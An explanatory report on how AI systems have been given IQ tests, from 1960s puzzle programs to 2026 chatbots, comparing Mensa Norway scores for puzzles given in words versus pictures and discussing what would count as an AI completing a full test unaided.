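# Can AI systems complete whole IQ tests on their own? Scores, trends and forecasts

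## What an IQ score is, and how machines were tested before chatbots

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a number that shows how one person's result on a mental test compares with other people's. Psychologists designed IQ tests for humans, at first to find schoolchildren who were falling behind, but programmers have been testing machines on the questions since the 1960s. Since 2024, reported scores for AI chatbots have risen from below the human average to the top few per cent.

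MIT Technology Review (2015) describes an IQ test as a set of questions and a database of results from people who have already answered them. Those results are the test's norms, and without them a raw score, such as 28 right answers out of 35, can't be converted into an IQ score.

The word "quotient" is a leftover. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a twelve-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old got 75. Modern tests instead measure how far a person stands from the average of a comparison group, in units of that group's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between one person's result and the average). They put the average at 100 and usually count 15 points for each standard deviation:

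IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

In an invented example, the comparison group averages 20 right answers with a standard deviation of 4, and someone gets 28 right. That is 8 answers, or two standard deviations, above the average, so the person's IQ is 100 + 15 × 2 = 130. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 97.7 per cent of people score below 130, which puts it at about the 98th percentile. That is roughly the score needed to join Mensa, the society for high scorers, which admits people in the top two per cent, according to Mensa's *Test Yourself*. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the average, and only about one person in 740 scores that high. Norms at that level are based on very few people, since even a comparison group of 1,700 would include only two or three of them.

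Examiners work out an IQ using tables printed by the test's publisher. The tables depend on age, so an older child needs more right answers for the same IQ. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, describe the steps for one Wechsler test for young children. The examiner adds up the points on each part, converts each total into a scaled score with the table for the child's age, adds the scaled scores and looks up the IQ in another table.

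One number can summarise many abilities because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern the general factor, or g. When Clearer Thinking, a not-for-profit project, gave 62 varied tasks to 3,691 people, nearly all the tasks correlated positively, and a single weighted average accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in scores. This pattern was found in people and may not hold for machines.

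### A short puzzle test and a long examination

Many of the IQ scores in headlines about AI come from matrix tests. Each question shows a grid of shapes with one cell missing, and the test-taker must infer it from the pattern. Raven's Progressive Matrices is the classic example. The most important one for this report is Mensa Norway's free online *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute limit. Each right answer earns one point and there is no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing is better than leaving a question blank.

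The result lies between 85 and 145. The test's ceiling is 145, so two test-takers who both reach it get the same score even if their abilities differ greatly. The lowest possible score, 85, is at about the 16th percentile, so the scale can't register a very poor performance.

Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* describes this home test as a good indication of a person's IQ level but not an authorised test, and distinguishes it from the supervised test that can lead to membership. Mensa International, which reuses the Norwegian puzzles on its own site, offers them for entertainment only.

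A full battery is a much bigger test, in which an examiner takes one person through many different subtests. A set of those subtests yields a single score, the full-scale IQ. The best-known batteries are the Wechsler scales, which have versions for adults and for children. The one that Ohlsson and colleagues used has 14 subtests. Most of its questions are open-ended, and the publisher requires a licensed clinical psychologist or a university researcher in psychology to score the answers. Publishers also guard the questions closely and release a new edition only every ten to twenty years. A reader who sees the claim "this AI has an IQ of 130" therefore has to find out whether it refers to 25 minutes of picture puzzles or a full battery.

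### Programs that took IQ questions before 2022

Histories of machines taking IQ-style tests usually start with a program called ANALOGY. *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) describes the program, which was designed to solve puzzles of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Such puzzles were common in American college-entrance tests of the time. ANALOGY could not process drawings, so Evans entered each figure by hand as coordinates, such as the position of a dot or the corners of a closed curve.

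The program then split each figure into separate objects and computed how they related (one inside another, one above another) and whether rotating, resizing or reflecting one object would produce another. Next, it wrote a rule that turned A into B. In Evans's main example, A shows a dot above a triangle that contains a rectangle, and B shows the rectangle to the left of the triangle, with the dot gone. The rule is to remove the dot and move the inner shape out to the left. For each candidate answer, ANALOGY loosened this rule just enough to turn C into that answer. It then picked the answer that had needed the least loosening.

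Evans could only estimate how well ANALOGY would score, because he had never given it a complete set of these problems from any test with published scores. College-preparatory students had a median of 17 right out of 30 in ninth grade and 20 in twelfth grade. He thought ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the same 30, and perhaps 25 after improvements he had already planned. Ohlsson and colleagues later wrote that Evans "found" how the program compared with students, which is slightly stronger than the 1964 paper supports.

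AI researchers then did little work of this kind for about twenty years, according to *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2017 survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. Cognitive scientists revived this work in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly to model how people solve the puzzles.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the next program, which was written to obtain an IQ score. Its roughly 960 lines of code looked for keywords in a typed question, used them to guess what kind of question it was, and applied a ready-made method. For instance, if a question contained "number" and "sequence", the program checked for arithmetic progressions, Fibonacci series and similar patterns. It could properly handle only two kinds of question: continuing a series of numbers or letters, and finding a group of letters that completes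 two or more words.

On twelve tests from books and websites, the program averaged 96.27, with scores from 59 to 112.5. Eight of the twelve were above 100. These scores are less surprising for so small a program given how it earned the points. A person reformatted most of the questions before entering them. When the program could not take a question, as with every picture puzzle, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average result of a blind guess, so a question with five options earned a fifth of a point. On a test like Mensa Norway's, which is all pictures, its entire score would have come from this credit for guessing.

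The choice of tests mattered just as much. Eight of the twelve came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck. The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on those, with an average of about 105 by my calculation, but it scored 59 and 60 on two of the web tests.

Ohlsson and colleagues doubt that anyone carefully normed these tests, and a score from a badly normed test is hard to compare with anything.

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering program Watson beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In *A challenge to Watson*, Detterman (2011) responded by offering to have intelligence researchers build a new battery of tests that would give a computer an actual IQ score. At the first of the challenge's two levels, programmers could supply data and ways of organising it after the fact. At the second, they had to fix all the algorithms before any data went in, and the machine had to organise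 the information unaided.

The challenge led to an argument, and the 2017 survey lists no IQ test taken by Watson. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, pointed out that the 2003 program, a third-year student's project, had already reached average scores on some tests. If testers responded by picking only questions that machines fail, the test would become something like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep bots out, and testers would have to replace the questions every time machines improved. They also objected that there is no population of machines to average over, so a machine's IQ can only be its place among people. The first objection is strongest against a program that does two things well and guesses at the rest, while the lack of machine norms is a problem for any machine, including chatbots.

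Ohlsson and colleagues came closest to a proper clinical test. Under licence, they gave ConceptNet 4 the real questions from the five verbal subtests of the Wechsler scale for children aged about four to seven. ConceptNet 4 was a store of everyday facts, collected from volunteers on the web and organised at MIT as links between concepts (for example, a penguin is found at a zoo). Fewer than 500 lines of extra code turned each question into a set of concepts and returned the best-matching fact of a suitable type. Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers.

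ConceptNet got a verbal IQ of 100, which is average, by the norms for four-year-olds. The same answers gave it an IQ of 88 by the norms for five-year-olds and 72 by the norms for seven-year-olds. The researchers had to choose an age for the comparison because a machine doesn't have one.

A verbal IQ on this scale needs only three of the five subtests, and the choice of three also affected the result, placing ConceptNet anywhere from the 21st to the 79th percentile of four-year-olds. It did well on defining words and on saying what two things have in common, but badly on "why" questions that call for common sense. In practice questions that the researchers made up, it answered that we shower to become clean, but that sunscreen is for "box". When it was given three clues to a lion, the last of which called it a big yellowish-brown cat, its top answer was "dog". Robert Sloan, who co-wrote the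 paper, said in UIC Today's *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* that scores this uneven in a child might be a sign that something was wrong. The paper itself warns against concluding that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, which seems right because very few children have such uneven scores.

By 2017, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had counted about thirty programs that had attempted intelligence-test questions, half of them from 2011 or later. Very few handled more than one kind of question. Programmers tended to build much of the solution into the program, so a good score was weak evidence that it could do anything beyond that kind of puzzle.

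### The models that take the tests now

A language model, by contrast, is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer in conversation. Nobody has to write a separate method for number series or word analogies, so the same model can attempt any question that can be written as text.

Many IQ questions don't fit into text. Thompson (2021), a former Mensa official, noted on the running page *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* that nearly all popular IQ tests were unsuitable for a text-only model, and marked the note as outdated in December 2022. Someone has to describe the picture in a matrix puzzle to such a model first, much as Evans did for ANALOGY. A multimodal model accepts pictures as well as text. Kosmos-1, which Microsoft researchers presented in early 2023, was an early multimodal model to attempt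 Raven-style puzzles as images, and the researchers reported that it was still far behind the average adult.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This helps with puzzles where the first rule it tries often fails and it has to try another. The leading chatbots of 2026 are generally both multimodal and reasoning models.

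## Deciding what counts as completing a whole IQ test without help

Whether an AI system has completed a whole IQ test without help depends on which test it took and what counts as help. A system can take a test in at least four ways. In the verbalised version, a person rewrites a matrix test in words and gives the model the text. In the image version, somebody writes a short script beforehand that sends the model the original pictures one by one. In a self-run test, an agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it click and type, opens the test's web page, answers the questions and submits its answers itself. In the fourth version, an examiner gives the system a full battery under the publisher's rules.

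As of October 2026, models have taken the verbalised and image versions of IQ tests many times, but there seems to be no published case of a model running the test itself. A system without hands also can't take a full battery as the publisher intends.

A sensible rule is to count as help only what a human test-taker wouldn't get. In a full IQ test battery, examiners read questions aloud to everyone and score everyone's answers, so neither counts as help. Describing the pictures in a matrix test to an AI system does count, because examiners don't describe them to sighted adults.

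### A matrix test rewritten in words

In March 2024, Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI, gave several chatbots IQ tests as pictures, and they failed. He explains in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the image, so he described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words. He tried to make the descriptions precise enough for a smart blind person to draw the puzzles. With these descriptions, GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85.

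Whoever describes the puzzles in words interprets the images for the model and may also do some of the reasoning. "The dot moves one corner clockwise in each cell" gives away the rule, while "top left, top right, bottom right" gives only the positions, so the model still has to find the rule. Someone also has to paste in the questions, ask again if the model refuses, find the chosen letter in a long reply and look up the score. Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85, so Lott also had to extend the scale. He subtracted 3 points for each correct answer below 13, which put random guessing at 63.5.

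A model could count as completing the verbalised version if someone who doesn't know the answers describes every puzzle in advance, the model gets each description once, and its first answers reach an agreed score.

The agreed score matters because a program can finish a test by guessing. Each Mensa Norway puzzle has six options, so a program that picks at random would get about 6 of the 35 right. The agreed minimum, an IQ of 85, is low, but it takes 13 right answers, which random guessing would reach only about three times in a thousand attempts.

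### The original pictures, sent by a script

TrackingAI also tests models that accept images. Lott writes in *Frequently Asked Questions* that the site's users can compare the models' answers with the public Mensa Norway questions. He does not publish the questions, answers or images of his offline test, which he keeps off the internet so that models can't have seen it. Outsiders can therefore check much more of a public result than of an offline one.

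A script removes the need for descriptions, but a person still crops each puzzle from its page, writes the prompt, and decides how the program will read the answer and what happens after a refusal. Lott's public log of answers has a column for the number of tries. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* says Lott's site repeats a prompt up to ten times if a model refuses, but the passage describes questions with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and it isn't clear whether the same rule covers the IQ test.

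Repeating a question after the model refuses to answer seems fairly harmless, but repeating it after a wrong answer gives the model a second chance that people don't get. Testers should therefore record the reason for each repeat in the log.

The 136 that CryptoSlate reported for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 was an average of the seven most recent completions, published without a measure of how much they varied. An average shows what a model can usually do better than one lucky run does, but it doesn't show how any single sitting went.

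Testers also have to say whether the test-taker is a single model or a team of models. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 older models an IQ test first published in 1996. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. They also tried a team in which one model answered, another criticised the answer, a third suggested a revision and the first tried again. A large critic improved a small model's score, but a small critic made a large model do worse. No human helped with the second attempts, but the score belongs to the team rather than to the model that gave the final answer.

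To meet the image version, a system has to answer every puzzle in one pass from the publisher's pictures, with no added description. The tester fixes the prompt, settings and number of retries beforehand and names every model involved. If the system still refuses after the last retry, that counts as a wrong answer. A program extracts the answer letters by a fixed rule.

### A test the system runs itself

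In a self-run test, a person gives the agent one instruction, such as "take the IQ test at this address and tell me the score", and then does nothing. The agent must handle any cookie notice, start the clock, click an answer to each puzzle and submit before time runs out. The website scores the test. If a person clicks a button, offers a hint or tells the agent to carry on, the attempt doesn't count. A continuous screen recording would be good evidence, but a screenshot of the result would not, because a person could have done some of the earlier steps.

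Mensa Norway's home test is an obvious candidate because it is free and needs only a browser, but it is just a practice test.

As of October 2026, no documented case has turned up of an agent taking an online IQ test from start to finish. The closest is probably TrackingAI's automatic testing, but the site's own software gives the model the questions. Someone may well have had an agent do this without writing it up, since it would take less than an hour.

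The indirect evidence comes from tests of agents on other computer work. In June 2026 the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators published *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, read the right amount off messy receipts, trace an order through email and bank records, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The researchers checked the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

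The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks within 500 steps. Its partial score, which includes credit for checkpoints reached, was 54.8 per cent. The model scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier set of tasks that take a person about two minutes each.

A 25-minute IQ test is between the two in length but is more like the short tasks. The agent repeats the same few actions on one website, and no puzzle depends on an earlier one. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents were mostly competent at clicking and typing. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed new information, skipped checks and guessed when they should have asked the user. On Mensa Norway's test, guessing is the right strategy, and one wrong click loses a point instead of failing the whole task. So 20.6 per cent probably underestimates how often an agent could finish an IQ test.

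There are two reasons for caution, though. The researchers hosted their own copies of websites, partly because live sites may block bots, as an IQ site might. They also limited the number of steps, whereas Mensa Norway's test has a time limit. If each puzzle takes two clicks, an agent has about 21 seconds per click, including the time needed to process the page and work out the answer.

Later results on the same benchmark are hard to compare with the June figure. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attempted all 108 tasks but could also run typed commands inside the virtual computer, whereas the main official baselines typically used screen actions alone. *RSIAgent* (2026) used a later release and only the 82 tasks that run offline. Both papers report partial scores as well as full completion, so a headline score of "over 50 per cent" could mean that an agent finished far fewer than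 half the tasks.

### A full battery given by an examiner

The current Wechsler scale for adults is the WAIS-5, which Pearson published in 2024 for people aged 16 to 90. Pearson's *Measure more with WAIS-5* lists 20 subtests in five domains. The ten primary subtests take about an hour, but the full-scale IQ needs only seven subtests, which take about 45 minutes. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, lists the seven, and its list fits Pearson's description of the test.

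Clinical papers describe many of the tasks. *Meta-Analysis of Cognitive Performance in Neurodevelopmental Disorders during Adulthood* describes tasks from the adult scale, and *Self-beneficial transactional social dynamics for cooperation in Shwachman-Diamond syndrome* describes subtests with the same names on the children's scale. An asterisk in the table marks the subtests that make up the full-scale IQ.

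| Subtest | What the person does | Main demands | Position of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbal Comprehension** | | | |
| Similarities* | Says how two words or ideas are alike | Hearing, speech | Can take it as text |
| Vocabulary* | Defines words | Hearing, speech | Can take it as text |
| Information | Answers general-knowledge questions | Hearing, speech | Can take it as text |
| Comprehension | Explains social situations and rules | Hearing, speech | Can take it as text |
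| **Visual Spatial** | | | |
| Block Design* | Copies a pattern with coloured blocks | Sight, handling blocks, speed | Cannot take it without a robot |
| Visual Puzzles | Chooses the pieces that form a shape | Sight, speed | Needs image input |
| **Fluid Reasoning** | | | |
| Matrix Reasoning* | Chooses the missing part of a pattern | Sight | Needs image input |
| Figure Weights* | Works out which shapes balance a scale | Sight, speed | Needs image input |
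| Arithmetic | Solves spoken problems mentally | Hearing, speech, speed | Can take it as text, with the numbers in view |
| Set Relations | Draws logical deductions | Depends on a format that Pearson's overview doesn't describe | Unclear |
| **Working Memory** | | | |
| Digit Sequencing* | Puts digits heard into ascending order | Hearing, speech | Trivial with the digits in view |
| Running Digits | Keeps track of digits as more arrive | Hearing, speech | Trivial with the digits in view |
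| Digits Forward, Digits Backward | Repeats digits in the same or reverse order | Hearing, speech | Trivial with the digits in view |
| Letter-Number Sequencing | Sorts a mixture of letters and numbers | Hearing, speech | Trivial with the list in view |
| Symbol Span | Remembers designs and their positions | Sight | Easier if the page stays in view |
| Spatial Addition | Remembers and combines positions | Sight, handling chips on the paper version | Needs image input and a way to mark positions |
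| **Processing Speed** | | | |
| Coding* | Copies symbols that go with numbers or shapes | Sight, pencil work, speed | Cannot take it without a robot |
| Symbol Search | Finds and marks symbols | Sight, pencil work, speed | Cannot take it without a robot |
| Naming Speed Quantity | Names quantities quickly | Sight, speech, speed | Possible with images and voice, but speed means little |

Two of the seven full-scale subtests, Block Design and Coding, require hands. People still do Coding and Symbol Search in a paper booklet when the examiner gives the rest of the test on iPads, so using a tablet doesn't solve the problem. Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale* lets examiners replace a subtest when, for example, a physical condition interferes with it, but they may replace only one in a full-scale IQ, and the replacement has to come from the same domain. A chatbot would need two replacements,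 so it can't get a valid full-scale IQ.

The Nonmotor Index is a version without motor tasks. It appears to use Visual Puzzles in place of Block Design and Naming Speed Quantity in place of Coding, judging by how Pearson compares the two scores. Pearson says that examiners can interpret it similarly to the full-scale IQ and can give all of it remotely. This makes it the most realistic target for an AI system, although Pearson warns that the replacement subtests make somewhat different demands. In Block Design, for instance, a person can try an arrangement, see that it's wrong and fix it, which Visual Puzzles doesn't allow.

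Researchers have so far adapted the battery to the models. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the previous edition, the WAIS-IV, into text and image prompts for six models. Trained clinical psychologists scored the replies. The researchers left out the subtests that needed hand movements, so they could not calculate a processing-speed score, and they reported no full-scale IQ. The study is informative about the separate abilities, but it doesn't meet the criterion for a full battery.

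A chatbot can take a subtest, such as memory for digits, without doing what the subtest is meant to measure. *An equal start*, a study of children, describes the usual procedure. The child listens to a sequence of numbers and repeats it, and the sequences get longer until the child fails twice at the same length. The child has to remember the numbers, but a chatbot gets them as text that stays in its input while it answers, so it only has to copy them. Reading the numbers aloud to a voice model may not solve this, since the recording can stay in the input too.

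Testers have differed on whether to include Digit Span, a test of short-term memory for numbers. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* left it out on the grounds that ChatGPT had no equivalent of the brain circuits that briefly store a number. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues included it, and all six models got 19, the top mark. Leaving it out seems better if the aim is to compare a model with people, because an automatic top mark raises the combined score without measuring memory.

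Much longer sequences can still separate one model from another. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote their own test with sequences of up to 1,600 items, whereas the WAIS-IV gives people at most nine. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified the matching sequence in two thirds of the questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two later models got them all right. But this test measures accuracy over long inputs and has no human norms.

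Speed scores are also hard to compare between people and chatbots. A person's time on Naming Speed Quantity reflects how quickly they recognise and name amounts, but a chatbot's time also depends on the server, the connection and how much reasoning its developer lets it do before answering. The same model could therefore score higher or lower on the human scale after a hardware change.

The strict criterion for a full battery therefore requires a qualified examiner to give all seven full-scale subtests, with the blocks, the paper booklet and the normal time limits, and to score them by the manual. Meeting it takes a robot as well as a model. A looser criterion is the complete Nonmotor Index over a video call, with the system seeing the pictures, hearing and speaking for itself. Reports should call the result a Nonmotor Index score and mention that the digits may have stayed in the system's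 input.

### Time limits, calculators and code

Testers who send questions through a script often set no time limit. Mensa Norway's test gives a person 25 minutes for 35 puzzles, or about 43 seconds each, and the person has to decide when to give up on a puzzle and move on. A script can send all 35 puzzles to separate copies of a model at once. If each copy thinks for 20 minutes, the test is over in 20 minutes, but the copies have spent almost 12 hours on it in total. A time limit is comparable with the human one only if a single copy works through the whole test.

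Extra time helps people more on some puzzles than on others. Pearson found that most people who solve a Matrix Reasoning question do so within 30 seconds, and that giving low scorers longer didn't lead to right answers. On Visual Puzzles and Figure Weights, low scorers could eventually find the right answers. This suggests that an untimed matrix score still has some value. However, reasoning models may benefit from time in a way that people don't, and Mensa Norway's puzzles are different from Pearson's, so testers should still report the time.

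Whether tools count as help is harder to decide, because many IQ tests date from before a test-taker could write a program in seconds. *The Ultra Test*, a Mega Society test for very high scorers, has unusually explicit rules. It permits a simple pocket calculator but bans help from other people and any use of computers, including spreadsheets, programs written by the test-taker, web search and online databases of number sequences. An agent that writes code to solve a puzzle would break these rules.

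The people in the comparison group had no computer, so the norms can't be used to judge how impressive a model's program is, especially as it may find the answer by trying thousands of possible rules against a grid. It is still reasonable to argue that code a model writes during the test is its own work, and that a person who wrote the same program in an exam would have shown real ability. Web search is harder to defend because an agent could look up the answers to a public test.

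Code that only enlarges part of a picture seems acceptable, because it does roughly what a person does by leaning closer to the screen. For a comparison with human norms, the main score should come from a run in which the system may enlarge pictures and write out its reasoning, but may not search the web, contact anyone or run code to solve puzzles. To see what the system can do with all its tools, a tester can repeat the test with code switched on and report that score separately.

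## Giving the questions in words or as pictures

The same model can score very differently on a matrix test depending on whether it reads a description of each puzzle or sees the original picture. In June 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 133 on the Mensa Norway test when given the questions in words and 86 when given the pictures. A score of 133 would put a person in the top two per cent, and 86 would put them in the bottom fifth. The gap has since nearly closed for some models, but not all.

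### Lott's experiment in 2024

Lott rewrote the Mensa Norway puzzles in words to find out how much of the chatbots' failure on the picture versions came from misreading the images and how much from poor reasoning. A wrong answer alone doesn't show the cause. The chatbots' written explanations suggested misreading in at least some cases, and on one puzzle a chatbot misidentified all six answer options.

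GPT-4 scored a low IQ of 85 when the puzzles were described in words. Random guessing would do that well over two sittings only about three times in 100,000, so GPT-4 was clearly solving some of them.

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, while Lott was writing up the results. He gave it the same descriptions of the puzzles in words, and it scored above 100, the human average. The chatbots he had tried by then couldn't get a valid score from the pictures.

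Bad vision was therefore a large part of the problem but not all of it, because GPT-4 still got 22 of the 35 puzzles wrong when they were described in words. The improvement also doesn't measure the effect of bad vision exactly, since a description can help with the thinking too.

Models that accept images still had trouble with some of these puzzles. In October 2024, *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (Cohen, 2024) reported on tests of such models by researchers at the University of Southern California, who used visual puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests.

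### One puzzle in both formats

In this invented puzzle, each cell of the grid is a small board of nine squares, some of them black. A description might list only the black squares:

| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | top left, centre | centre, bottom right | top left, bottom right |
| **Row 2** | top right, middle left | middle left, bottom middle | top right, bottom middle |
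| **Row 3** | top left, top right, centre | top right, centre, bottom left | ? |

A square is black in the third cell if it is black in exactly one of the first two. This rule is easy to apply when the squares are listed in words, because the model doesn't have to visualise anything. In the last row, "top right" and "centre" appear in both lists, so the model removes them and is left with "top left" and "bottom left".

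The description already contains some of the analysis needed to solve the puzzle. It divides each cell into separate squares, although two black squares that touch at a corner could look like one diagonal shape. It lists which squares are black but not how thick the lines are, so the model knows which feature matters. It also uses the same name for the same position in every cell, so an overlap between two pictures appears as a repeated word. Even a description precise enough to draw the puzzle from, which was Lott's aim, can contain all these clues.

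With the picture, the model has to find the squares itself. The eight boards in the grid and the six among the answer options have 126 squares in total. If a model reads each square correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will read the whole puzzle correctly only about 28 per cent of the time. Not every mistake leads to a wrong answer, but a model with perfect logic could still lose a lot of points by misreading squares.

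Some rules are harder to work out in words. Suppose the pattern instead makes a quarter turn clockwise from one cell to the next. A person looking at the picture may simply see the shape turn. In words, "top left, top middle, centre" becomes "top right, middle right, centre" and then "bottom right, bottom middle, centre". Nothing in the wording looks like a turn, so the model has to work out where each square goes. Irregular or curved shapes are harder still, because a short description can't be exact.

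The verbalised version is therefore partly a different test, easier on some puzzles and harder on others. Mensa Norway's norms come from people who saw the pictures, so a model that scores an IQ of 130 on the verbalised version is being compared with them. It's hard to say how fair that comparison is without a group of people who also took the test in words.

### The same models in both formats

TrackingAI gives the public Mensa Norway test both in words and as pictures. It allows up to ten tries after a refusal and counts the latest answer. Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) mentions the ten-try limit while describing the IQ test, so the limit probably applies to the scores below.

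The table's June 2025 scores come from a list of TrackingAI results that Mr Branding (2025) reposted. The December pair comes from Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025), and the April 2026 results come from Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026).

| Date | Model | In words | As pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | o3 | 133 | 86 | 47 |
| June 2025 | Gemini Pro | 124 | 96 | 28 |
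| June 2025 | Claude 4 Opus | 118 | 80 | 38 |
| June 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 118 | 97 | 21 |
| June 2025 | Grok-3 Think | 111 | 62 | 49 |
| June 2025 | o1-pro | 102 | 79 | 23 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 91 | 63 | 28 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 135 | 12 |
| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 | 12 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 141 | 132 | 9 |
| April 2026 | GPT 5.3 | 136 | 109 | 27 |
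| April 2026 | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 | −6 |
| April 2026 | Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 | 48 |
| April 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 | 31 |
| April 2026 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 | 12 |
| April 2026 | GPT 5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 | −72 |

In June 2025 all seven models scored higher when the questions were in words than when they were pictures, by an average of 33 points. In April 2026 the average gap was 19 points, leaving out GPT 5.4 Pro, whose text score looks like a mistake. The two lists contain different models, so following one developer at a time is more informative. Google's gap fell from 28 points to 9, and xAI's fell from 49 to 12. The gap for Anthropic's largest model grew by 10 points between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.6 Opus, as the score in words rose by 12 points and the picture score by only 2. A picture score of 82 corresponds to about 12 right answers out of 35,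 while guessing would give about 6.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), dated 5 June, gives Claude 4 Sonnet a score of 127 in words, but Mr Branding's list from eight days later gives it 118. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 9-point gap and GPT 5.4 Thinking's 6-point advantage with pictures could both be noise of this sort, but a 48-point gap is much too big to be explained that way.

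Two of the text scores are odd. Analytics Vidhya gives GPT-5.2 Pro 147, but Mensa Norway's maximum is 145, so either the scale was extended or the number is wrong. The 73 for GPT 5.4 Pro corresponds to about nine right answers, which is hard to believe when the model got the maximum score with pictures. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports the same 73 on the public test for GPT 5.5 Pro, which scored 130 on TrackingAI's offline test. A fault in collecting the answers seems more likely than a real weakness, and the two 73s may be the same result listed under two model names.

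"Text-only" on the list means that a model was given the questions in words. o3 appears twice because it took the test once in each format. News reports have often misread the label as a description of what the models could do. Voronoi wrote in 2025 that the top ten were text-only models and that vision models ranked lower. Mr Branding concluded that models trained purely on language were beating multimodal ones, and Electronics360 (2025) also described the leaders as models that couldn't read images.

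By July 2026, the gap between word and picture scores had apparently closed for one family of models on the offline test. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports a score of 136 for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, and the same level for the vision versions. The offline questions aren't on the internet, so these picture scores are better evidence that the models can read new puzzles than scores on the public test would be. However, since several versions got exactly 136, they may be close to the highest score the test can measure, and a gap could still exist on harder pictures.

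By April 2026, at least four models had scored above 130 on Mensa Norway's test when given the original pictures. The leading models therefore no longer need somebody to describe the puzzles, as AI systems did for most of 2025.

### Models and people on three adapted tests

TrackingAI doesn't test people in the two formats. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports results for small groups of people as well as ten multimodal models released in 2025. The researchers, at KAIST in South Korea, adapted three psychological tests into a set called NeuroCognition: matrix puzzles modelled on Raven's, a search task for spatial memory, and a card-sorting test.

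The picture matrices were 140 puzzles from an existing computer-generated collection, each shown as a single image of the grid and its eight answer options. For the text matrices, a program generated 200 new puzzles with a string of characters in each cell. For example, the strings might grow by two characters at each step along a row, or always contain an even number of vowels.

Nine people averaged 43 per cent on the text puzzles when given eight options, and 44 per cent when they had to write the missing string themselves. For the picture puzzles, the researchers used people's average from an older study, which was 81 per cent.

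Models showed the opposite pattern. Grok 4 Fast got 69 per cent of the text puzzles right but only 10 per cent of the picture puzzles, slightly less than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-5 got 54 per cent in text and 28 per cent in pictures. Qwen3-VL-235B did best on pictures, with 49 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 40 per cent.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the text puzzles are not descriptions of the pictures. People may have struggled with the text puzzles because counting vowels is tedious. They rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7.

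The search task is a better comparison because the game stays the same in both formats. A token is in one of several boxes, and the player opens one box at a time to find it. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, and so on until every box has had a turn. The hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens, so there are 24 finds to make. Haznitrama and colleagues calculated the score like this:

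score = (tokens found ÷ tokens to find) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses)

Avoidable errors include reopening a box for no reason and naming a box that doesn't exist. In text, GPT-5 completed the hard version without any errors and scored 1.000. With only a picture, it still found all the tokens but scored 0.631. It took about 99 guesses instead of 56, and about 38 of them were avoidable errors. When the researchers added text to the picture, the score rose to 0.989.

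The models could see a list of all their earlier moves. Eleven people given the same list did about equally well in both formats, averaging 0.957 on the hard picture version and 0.970 on the hard text version. They did worse without the list, and blamed forgetting. GPT-5 had nothing to remember but still made mistakes when it had to read the state of the game from a picture.

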